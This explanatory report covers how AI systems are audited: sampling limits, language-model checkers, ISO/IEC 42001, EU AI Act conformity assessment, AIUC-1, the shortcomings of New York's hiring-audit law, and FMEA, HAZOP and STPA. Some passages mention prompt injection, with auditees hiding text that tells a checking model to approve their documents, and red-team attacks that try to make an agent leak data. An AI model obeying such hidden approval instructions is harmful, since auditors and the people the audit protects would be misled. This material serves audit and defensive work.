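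(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 4.9%. This means that if the true rate were 4.9% or higher, a sample with no failures would turn up at most one time in twenty. The result is weaker than "no failures found" may suggest, because at a rate of 4.9% the retailer would have paid nearly 200 large refunds without approval.

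Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a good approximation of the limit, here 5%. The auditor would need 299 clean cases, about five times as many, to lower the limit to 1%. A single failure among the 60 cases would raise the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that every refund had the same chance of selection. If the auditor takes all 60 from March, the result applies only to March. If the retailer changed the approval software halfway through the year and the auditor draws 30 cases from each half, the limit has to be calculated separately for each version. Thirty clean cases only put a version's failure rate below about 9.5%. Auditors often pick the largest or strangest cases instead, which is a good way to find problems but gives no estimate of how common they are.

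Sampling is also poorly suited to harms that should never happen. If an auditor makes 500 scripted attempts to extract another customer's address and all of them fail, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the success rate. But that limit applies only to attacks like the scripted ones, and real attackers can use other methods.

A clean sample also doesn't show that the criterion was the right one. A customer who splits a large refund into small ones never appears among the 4,000, so no sample of them would reveal this. The employee may also have approved fraudulent claims, and the audit would count each of those as a success.

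### Checking with software and language models

An auditor can avoid sampling error by checking every case. For fixed fields such as amounts, times and employee numbers, an ordinary database query can test all 4,000 refunds in seconds. Language models can check text as well, for example by searching a vendor's documents for each item a standard requires, or by reading the reason an employee gave for every approval. But they make mistakes, so the auditor has to measure reading error instead of sampling error.

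A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well a language model checks compliance. Suppose a refund policy requires a specific reason for each approval, and 200 of 4,000 approval notes lack one. The model correctly flags 180 of these and wrongly flags 190 of the 3,800 adequate notes. It judges 94.75% of the notes correctly, but a program that passed every note without reading it would score 95% and miss all 200 inadequate notes.

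Counting the two kinds of error separately is more informative. The model in this invented example missed 10% of the bad notes, and about half of its 370 flags were false alarms. It would still save the auditor a lot of work, because a person could read the 370 flagged notes instead of all 4,000. The 20 bad notes among the 3,630 that the model passed are harder to deal with. If the auditor reads 60 of the passed notes and finds nothing wrong, the sampling formula still allows for more than 170 missed notes.

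To estimate the error rates in a real audit, the auditor needs a set of cases that people have judged without seeing the model's answers. Ideally, two people judge each case. If they often disagree, the criterion is too vague, and a better model won't help. The auditor should repeat the measurement whenever the model or its instructions change, and should not assume that a rate measured on refund notes applies to technical documentation.

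If an auditor uses a language model to check documents, the auditee could run the same model beforehand and rewrite the documents until they pass, or hide text in them that instructs the model to approve them. A language model can also check only what the auditee has written. If the auditee's report gives an impact ratio of 85%, the model can confirm that the report contains the figure, but someone still has to recompute it from the data.

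Automated tests of the system itself provide more direct evidence. Software can send the customer-service agent hundreds of scripted attacks, and a language model can judge whether each one worked. Where possible, the auditor should rely on the payment records instead of the model's judgment, because they show whether money left the account, regardless of what the agent wrote.

### Grading failures and reaching a conclusion

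Suppose two of the 60 sampled refunds lacked a valid approval. One was for €210, and the employee approved it an hour late. The other was for €9,000 and went out through an account that bypasses the approval step. Both count equally in the failure rate, but the second is far more serious because anyone with access to that account could pay out any amount.

The auditor therefore grades each failure by the harm it could do, its cause, how far it extends, and whether another control would have caught it. Certifiers of management systems commonly grade a nonconformity, or unmet requirement, as major if it casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results, and as minor otherwise. The late approval would probably be minor, but the bypass would be major even if it had happened only once.

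The retailer then has to take corrective action, which CEN-CENELEC defines as eliminating the causes of a nonconformity and preventing its recurrence. Recovering the €9,000 repairs the damage but doesn't meet that definition. To meet it, the retailer would have to close the account or add an approval step to it. The auditor should check the change and then test a new set of refunds, since the old sample can't show whether the change worked.

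The auditor decides for each criterion whether the auditee met it, failed it, or did not supply enough evidence to tell. Missing evidence should not count as a pass. The auditor then reaches an overall conclusion by applying a rule from the audit plan, for example that one major nonconformity is enough to withhold a certificate. An auditee that dislikes the result can reasonably dispute the evidence, but asking to narrow the scope is usually not reasonable. Desai argues that evaluators must be able to defend their evidence when an auditee objects. If the scope changes after a finding, the report should include both the change and the finding.

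### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Several schemes provide ready-made criteria and a procedure. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. It applies to the organisation, and most of its criteria concern documentation and process. The ranking tool's vendor could hold a valid certificate even if its tool had an impact ratio of 70%, as long as the vendor had assessed and handled the risk as the standard requires.

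An organisation obtains the certificate from a certification body, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. According to Sensiba, an American audit firm, the American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for this standard in September 2024. BSI, a British certifier, reports in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it is now accredited by ANAB and by the Dutch and British accreditation bodies.

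The rules for certifiers came later, in July 2025, when ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, its general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). Its topics include auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, sampling across several sites, and checks between certifications. A mandatory annex covers audit time, and another annex gives worked examples. Audit time matters because certifiers compete for clients, and one that spends two days on an audit can undercut one that spends six. Rules on time make this harder, but an organisation's certificate is still not evidence about a particular AI system.

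### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment of that system before selling it. The assessment follows one of two main routes. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. Under the other route, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation.

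Article 43 of the Act assigns hiring systems to internal control, although Verma and colleagues include them among the systems that notified bodies evaluate. The ranking tool's vendor would therefore assess its own product, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. Authorities can investigate later. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main stand-alone systems that may need a notified body. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover the requirements. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the procedure in the law on that product.

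A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request. Commission officials review its content before it is cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Once it is cited, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Such a standard is valuable to a provider assessing its own system because it replaces phrases like "effectively overseen" with something more definite.

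The standards have been slow to arrive. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write them, announced the first one, which covers quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. Its presumption of conformity concerns Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The standard therefore supports a process criterion, and a vendor that follows it still has to show separately that people can oversee its tool.

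An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute for EN 18286. In a webinar, BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with existing standards. It found that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, covers the regulatory compliance strategy that Article 17 requires, which includes conformity assessment.

Other standards are at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft open for comment in May. Its *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, went out for comment the same month, and publication was forecast for May 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if the comment stage went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, when the vote is skipped, the comments are addressed only in the next version. Auditors may therefore have to use criteria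 with known faults until that version is published.

Meanwhile, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in its recitals include late standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. If the logging standard appears on time, the ranking tool's vendor will have about six months to apply it. A vendor that waits for every standard before starting its documentation is taking a considerable risk. A trial assessment in 2026 would show which records it is failing to keep.

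### SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification

The customer-service agent would more likely fall under a commercial scheme such as SOC 2. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the framework for this examination, the Trust Services Criteria, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) maintains. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period. The criteria may soon change. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments on a revision until 15 January 2027.

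SOC 2 was not written for AI agents. It can show whether the retailer restricts who may edit the agent's instructions, but not whether a customer can talk the agent into giving a refund. AIUC-1 is meant to fill that gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* on 19 October that the AICPA and AIUC had partnered to offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification, with the technical tests repeated every quarter.

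Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the procedure, which typically takes four to eight weeks. After the client chooses which agents to include, AIUC looks for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. AIUC then tests the agent with realistic attacks, such as attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, an accredited audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm to be accredited. The technical tests improve on schemes that examine only an organisation's processes, because they measure how the agent itself behaves.

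The main doubts are about independence. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if a certified agent caused damage. That is a real incentive, but it extends only to insured losses. AIUC would lose nothing if, for example, an agent gave thousands of customers slightly wrong advice about returns and none of them made a claim.

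AIUC also helps clients fix their safeguards before it tests them. Desai, whose firm audits against AIUC-1, writes that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the same firm helped design the controls under review. The separate auditor reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the auditor relies on AIUC's technical tests.

AIUC-1 emphasizes testing, but Zeltser notes that documentation alone can satisfy some of its safety and society controls. The standard also doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also ask which edition of the criteria the auditor used. According to Sensiba, AIUC revises the standard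 every quarter, so two agents certified in the same year may have passed different tests.

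## How compliance audits miss problems

The best-documented cases of compliance audits missing problems involve New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied to automated hiring tools since July 2023. Researchers have studied the audits that employers published and those they apparently didn't publish.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's AI hiring law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion, if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

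The auditor has to report the impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group) for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For tools that only score applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure. Readers usually compare the ratio with 0.8, the threshold of the 80% test, but American regulators treat it as a rule of thumb, not as the legal definition of discrimination.

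### How the impact ratio can hide a disparity

The city's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two employers use the applicant-ranking tool and the auditor combines their results.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 100 of 150 | 110 of 150 | 0.91 |

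Employer B selects women at half the rate of men, but it can publish a ratio of 0.91 by pooling its data with employer A's. Employer A selects nearly everyone and supplies 90 of the 100 women selected, so its results hide the disparity at employer B.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the same effect in real data. They analysed about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. Overall, its models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black candidates and 58.3% of those from White candidates, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. (Employer B's figures would meet both conditions.) After correcting for the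 number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to the positions with adverse impact.

These figures exclude the roughly 60% of applicants whose race was not recorded, but they still show how much a vendor-wide average can hide. University researchers had earlier inspected seven pymetrics models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. That check covered how pymetrics built those models, so it could not show the results for every job.

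The measure for scoring tools has a different fault. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that comparing the share of each group above the median misses differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose the ranking tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 are men and 2 are women, the ratio for interviews is 2% divided by 18%, or 0.11.

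Missing data can make even a well-chosen ratio unreliable. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 83% of them, the auditors lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To show how much this could matter, the researchers assumed everyone with missing data belonged to one group and calculated that group's highest and lowest possible selection rates.

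In one example, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Suppose the tool also assessed 60 people of unknown sex. If all 60 were women whom it rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40 of 160, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.5. If all 60 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.25. Under this kind of extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The share falls to 28% under the more plausible assumption that the missing applicants resemble the known ones, which still leaves many results in doubt.

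An auditor without enough real data may use test data instead, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. An audit of random scores can produce a reassuring ratio without measuring anything about the tool.

### People and decisions outside the audit

Local Law 144 requires no figures on age or disability, so an auditor can follow it exactly and never learn that a tool rejects older applicants. The law also doesn't specify how much of the hiring process the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the audit could cover the tool alone, the entire decision in which an employer uses it, or part of that decision.

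A broader audit in Barcelona found disparities that the narrowest of these choices can miss. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined seven stages of hiring at the city's employment agency, from the employer's first request to the final shortlist. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies over five years. Overall, outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 79% of the rate for men, and women aged 46 to 55 were also at a disadvantage.

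The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. An impact ratio cannot reveal this kind of exclusion, because a group that never enters the process has no selection rate. The auditor noticed the gap only by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics.

Criteria can also be too narrow for the way an organisation uses them. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers read three AI governance frameworks line by line for recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. The frameworks were the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST, a data protection toolkit from the British privacy regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Four industry experts then checked the results.

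The researchers identified 136 concerns. By their count, the NIST framework left 69% of its identified risks unaddressed, and the ICO toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. These percentages depend on which concerns the researchers recorded and how severe they judged them to be, so they don't measure the share of all possible attacks. The British and EU documents were never meant to be security standards, and the researchers mainly criticise organisations that use them as if they were. An auditor who checked the customer-service agent against ALTAI could truthfully report that it passed, and the retailer might wrongly conclude that an attacker could not manipulate the agent.

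### Duties that a company can avoid

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search employers' websites and job listings for audits, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in late 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

These numbers don't prove that employers broke the law on a large scale. An employer with no visible audit may not use a hiring tool at all, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or commissioned an audit and hidden the result. It may also have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

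Employers have a lot of room to decide that they are exempt. Under the city's 2023 rules, a tool used alongside other factors is covered if its score counts for more than any other factor, or if the employer uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer gives an interview a weight of 40%, and the ranking tool's score and a work sample 30% each, and concludes that it needs no audit. But if its recruiters never look past the first page of the ranking, the tool alone decides who gets an interview. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

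Publishing an unfavourable audit also creates a legal risk for the employer. A rejected applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit, which could cost far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from a companion study, *Auditing Work* by Groves and co-authors (2024), in which several auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 80% test. The auditors have a commercial interest in the demand for audits, but they also see results that the public cannot.

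In the published reports that Wright and colleagues collected, nearly all of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. Employers withholding bad results could explain this, but so could better tools. In the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers don't withhold every bad result. The two findings are compatible because a single report often contains dozens of ratios.

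These incentives illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but employers know that lawyers and regulators look for a ratio of at least 0.8. An employer can improve its published ratio without changing whom it hires, for instance by pooling its data with data from an employer that has a higher ratio, or by choosing a more favourable period. An auditor who sees many results just above 0.8 and few just below it should ask how the auditee chose the data.

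### Criteria that no longer fit the technology

American bank regulators have long issued guidance on model risk, meaning the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the 2026 revision leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, which can act on its own, because the regulators consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving".

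Suppose a bank uses a customer-service agent like the retailer's. An auditor who takes criteria only from this guidance could examine the bank's credit-scoring models thoroughly but would have no criteria for checking the agent. The regulators' caution is understandable, since a detailed rule might soon be wrong, and they at least warn auditors by stating the exclusion. But the bank still has to manage an agent that can talk to customers and perhaps move money, so someone needs to assess it without waiting for revised guidance.

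The evidence can also become outdated while the criterion stays the same. Gerchick and colleagues compared 2023 audits with later audits of the same tools and found that some from 2024 appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits. Such an audit provides no new information about the tool, despite its later date. In Barcelona, the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a result from either year would have been a poor guide to the other.

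### Weak enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, so the auditors tested the city's hotline by calling it. Operators misrouted 75% of the test calls, and those complaints never reached the department.

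The department had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had published and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Some of these may not be violations, but a few borderline cases can't explain so large a difference. The department's reviewers had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

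The city has since taken steps to improve enforcement. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning the law firm sent to clients in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm also expects more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Another local law, New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, requires research into how such tools affect employees.

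These changes should help with complaints and careless reviews. They will do less about missing audits unless investigators also challenge employers that say the law doesn't apply to them.

The federal protection behind the city's law has become less secure. Local Law 144 relies on other laws to forbid discriminatory results. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking protections against disparate impact, which is harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral. Burrows chaired the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. If that agency pursues fewer such cases, an employer has less reason to worry about a published ratio of 0.5. Private lawsuits remain possible. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that the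 judge in a lawsuit against the software company Workday has ruled that federal anti-discrimination law can treat the vendor as an employer.

Weak outside checks matter more when companies overestimate their own compliance. *APPRAISE* (Dey and Bhaumik, 2024) surveyed 34 organisations in the Netherlands, scored their compliance with the EU's AI Act, and compared the scores with what the organisations claimed. The average score was low, and most of the organisations overstated their compliance. The sample is small, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so a low score did not mean that an organisation had broken the law. The overstatement is still a concern for hiring systems, because their providers will assess their own conformity under the Act.

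### Which failures open questions would cure

An auditor who suspects one of these failures can look for its warning sign and then decide whether a more open-ended assessment would help.

| Cause | Warning sign | Would open questions help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | The measure uses a different cut-off or group of jobs from the real decision | Yes, if someone then adopts a better measure |
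| Narrow scope | Complaints concern people or steps that nobody audited | Yes, if the auditor has access to them |
| Avoidable duty | Far fewer audits exist than tools in use | Rarely, because an exempt company need not admit an auditor |
| Outdated criterion | The system has abilities that the criteria don't mention, or the data predate the current version | Partly: they can find new harms, but someone must still update the criteria |
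| Weak enforcement | A second reviewer finds many more breaches than the regulator did | No, unless the regulator asks them and acts on the answers |

When an audit uses the wrong measure, the auditor could ask at what point an applicant loses the chance of a job. If recruiters say they interview only the top 20 applicants, the auditor can compute the impact ratio at that cutoff, separately for each employer and type of job. Once this open question has led to the right measure, auditors can apply it every year as a fixed criterion.

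When an audit's scope is narrow, the auditor could ask who never reaches the tool and what recruiters do with its output. Some auditors already go beyond the required calculation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits for Local Law 144 that also cover the company's governance and risk assessment. But auditors don't always get the information they ask for. In Barcelona, the vendor of the search platform didn't disclose its matching method to the employment agency or the auditor.

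Open-ended questions can do little when an employer can avoid the audit altogether. A few interviews at the employer that gives the score a weight of 30% might reveal that the tool really decides who advances, but that employer has concluded that it needs no audit, so no auditor visits. Lawmakers would have to change the audit requirement itself. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

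### The case for keeping fixed rules

Enforcement would be harder if cities responded to the record of Local Law 144 by abandoning fixed requirements and asking auditors to investigate freely, since a regulator can penalise a visible breach of a fixed rule. Because the Comptroller's staff and the city had compared the same documents with the same requirements, the staff could show that the city had overlooked problems. If both had written open-ended assessments, the city could have replied that its reviewers had different priorities.

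The law also requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of the audits. A regulator can act on such an omission without a theory of fairness. An employer that clearly falls under the law and posts no audit for 90 days could face a fine of up to $135,000 if the city counts one violation per day.

But these breaches concern missing documents and dates. Because the law sets no minimum impact ratio, the city cannot use it to penalise an employer for a very low one. Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum, even an arbitrary and blunt one. On its own, a minimum would give employers more reason to pool their data favourably or claim an exemption. It would work better if employers also had to report each type of job separately and submit every audit to a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues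 recommend. Employer B would then have to report its ratio of 0.50, and the city could act on it.

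## Carrying out an open-ended risk assessment

An auditor who has no list of criteria still needs a method. Without one, the review may cover only what the auditee finds easy to discuss. *AI assurance* (2023), a survey by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, found no standard process for assessing AI risks. A workable order is to describe the system, interview people, search for hazards, judge how serious each one is, and examine the controls against it. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as the customer-service agent having access to every customer's address.

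### Describing the system and the people it affects

The auditor begins by drawing a diagram of the system as it operates, which usually includes much more than the model. For the customer-service agent, the diagram would show the language model, the retailer's instructions, the order database, the courier's tracking data, the payment system and the employees who approve large refunds. Technical documents are a good starting point, but the auditor should correct the diagram by walking through a few real conversations.

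*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) recommends drawing the boundary around the way people develop and use a system, because developers have little direct control over what a model learns. It also warns against assuming that each part has a fixed role. One of its cases was a Dutch system, still in development, for warning doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Officially, the system only supports the doctor's decision. But if a hospital requires doctors to act on its warnings, the system in effect controls the doctors. The applicant-ranking tool could gain the same power if an employer made recruiters justify every departure from the ranking in writing.

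The auditor can use prompts to avoid drawing only the technical parts. Vadlamani and colleagues take six from a NIST report: how well the system performs its function, the infrastructure around it, how people interact with it, safety and security, compliance, and large-scale effects. The infrastructure prompt might lead the retailer's auditor to ask what the agent tells customers when the tracking service is down.

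The auditor then lists the people who could be harmed, including those who never use the system. For example, the agent might give a stranger the address of someone who took no part in the conversation, or a courier may get the blame for parcels that customers falsely report missing. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers "a risk to who?" one of the most important questions in any assessment, because a company may think first of its money and reputation while the public thinks of harm to people.

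### Interviewing with open questions

An open question lets the person interviewed decide how to answer. Asking "Do you check large refunds?" encourages a yes, while asking "What happened with the last large refund you handled?" gives the auditor a case to follow up.

Suppose an employee answers that she looked at the courier's record and approved the refund. The auditor asks what she does when the record is blank. She explains that a blank record usually means a lost parcel, so she approves those refunds too. The auditor asks to see the most recent example and finds that the courier recorded the delivery six hours after she approved the refund. The auditor has now found an unwritten rule and a case where it led to a mistaken refund.

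Follow-up questions matter more than the opening one. The auditor can usefully ask people to describe a specific occasion, explain how they know something, and say what they do when the normal procedure doesn't work and who would disagree with them. The auditor should interview managers and staff separately, since managers tend to describe the procedure, while staff tend to describe how they work around it. If their accounts differ, the auditor can look for a record that resolves the difference. The notes should separate what people saw themselves from what they heard from others.

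Interviews can take much longer than auditees expect. *From Silos to Systems* describes a study of an automated insulin system in which the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the sepsis system, she relied mainly on one preliminary meeting and a published paper. Auditors may also have to work with this little information, but they should then be less confident that they understand the system.

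### Failure mode and effects analysis

People mention only the problems they remember and are willing to discuss. Safety engineers have methods for searching a system more evenly. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, the analyst lists the functions of each component, or the steps of a process, and works out how each could fail. The analyst then records the effect and cause of each failure, and any control that would detect it.

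Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, looked for functions that don't work at all, work only partly, do too much or do something unintended. For example, the agent is supposed to pass difficult conversations to an employee. It might pass on none of them, or only those in English. It might pass on so many that employees stop reading them carefully, or attach one customer's conversation to another customer's account. If it passes on only English conversations, customers who write in Polish never reach a person. The cause might be a list of trigger phrases written only in English, and a weekly count of handovers by language would reveal the problem.

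*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI. The failures it lists include faulty planning and actions by an agent, changes in the tools the agent uses, unclear escalation paths, and people trusting automation too much. For instance, if the courier renames a field in its tracking data, the agent might treat every parcel as undelivered.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied FMEA to a system that generates images from text. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems and held workshops with 15 artists. They identified 22 ways that the preparation of training data alone could fail. One was that a filter meant to remove foreign languages might also remove new English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups. Artists from those groups might then find the system useless for their work. The researchers knew of no earlier public discussion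 of this problem.

FMEA is best at finding harm that begins when one part or step fails. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) likewise describes FMEA as focused on individual components and functions. An analyst can therefore complete an FMEA carefully and still miss harm that occurs while every part is working.

### Guide-word analysis

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team states how a process should work and then uses guide words to imagine how it could deviate. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the international standard for the method. In the basic procedure described in course material from the University of Idaho, the team picks a component, notes its intended operation, chooses a parameter such as flow, and combines it with words such as "more", "none" and "reverse". For each deviation that makes sense, the team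 looks for causes and consequences and asks whether the existing protection is adequate.

An assessor can treat the agent's refunds as a flow of money. The intended operation might be to pay the price of a returned item once, to the card the customer used.

| Guide word | Possible deviation | What the auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent promises a refund but sends nothing | Promises in conversations without a matching payment |
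| More | The customer receives the refund twice | Repeated payments for one item |
| Less | The agent deducts a discount that the customer never had | Differences between price and refund |
| Reverse | The agent charges the card again | New charges after a return |
| As well as | The customer gets a refund and a replacement | Orders that appear in both systems |
| Part of | The agent refunds one item from a return of three | Returns with items still unpaid |
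| Other than | The money goes to a different card | Changes of card shortly before a refund |

The "as well as" row might lead the team to discover that refunds and replacements run on separate systems that don't check each other. HAZOP is good at finding such deviations, but only deviations from a stated intention. If the returns policy itself is unfair to customers who can't print a label, the agent could follow it perfectly and the guide words would probably not reveal the problem.

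*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP among the strategies it considers for systems built on language models. Published trials of HAZOP on AI systems seem much rarer than trials of FMEA, so the case for using HAZOP on an agent rests mostly on its record in other industries.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Some accidents happen even though nothing has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars brought Washington State's ferries to a standstill. To deter thieves, the rental company had fitted a device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars on board, and tow trucks had to remove the cars.

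System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions. The analyst describes the system in terms of controllers, which may be people, organisations or software, the actions they take to control something, and the feedback they receive. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss need not be physical: *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes the loss of fairness and reputation.
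2. Draw who or what controls each part, and what feedback comes back.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. For each action, consider whether it could be hazardous to take it, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why a controller might act in that way, for example because of missing feedback or a mistaken belief.

For the customer-service agent, one loss is the retailer's money, and one hazard is a refund for a parcel that arrived. The employee controls the payment by approving it. Her approval is unsafe if she gives it before the courier has updated the record. She does so because she believes that a blank record means a lost parcel, and nobody tells her when the delivery appears later. An analyst who looks only for a broken part could easily miss the problem, because the agent reports the record correctly, the employee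 does what she thinks is right, and the payment system pays the approved amount.

The auditor can turn the hazard into a requirement by inverting it, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does for hazards from advanced AI. Here, the requirement would be that the retailer must not refund a missing parcel while its status is unknown. The retailer could meet it by holding such refunds for 48 hours.

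*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI in general, that an AI system may operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. In the sepsis case, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon point out that an audit of the model alone could report acceptable accuracy even if a doctor misreads the warning and makes the wrong diagnosis. They also found that retraining or wider use can change what an AI system does faster than anyone updates the safeguards, a cause of hazards that analysts of conventional machines don't typically consider.

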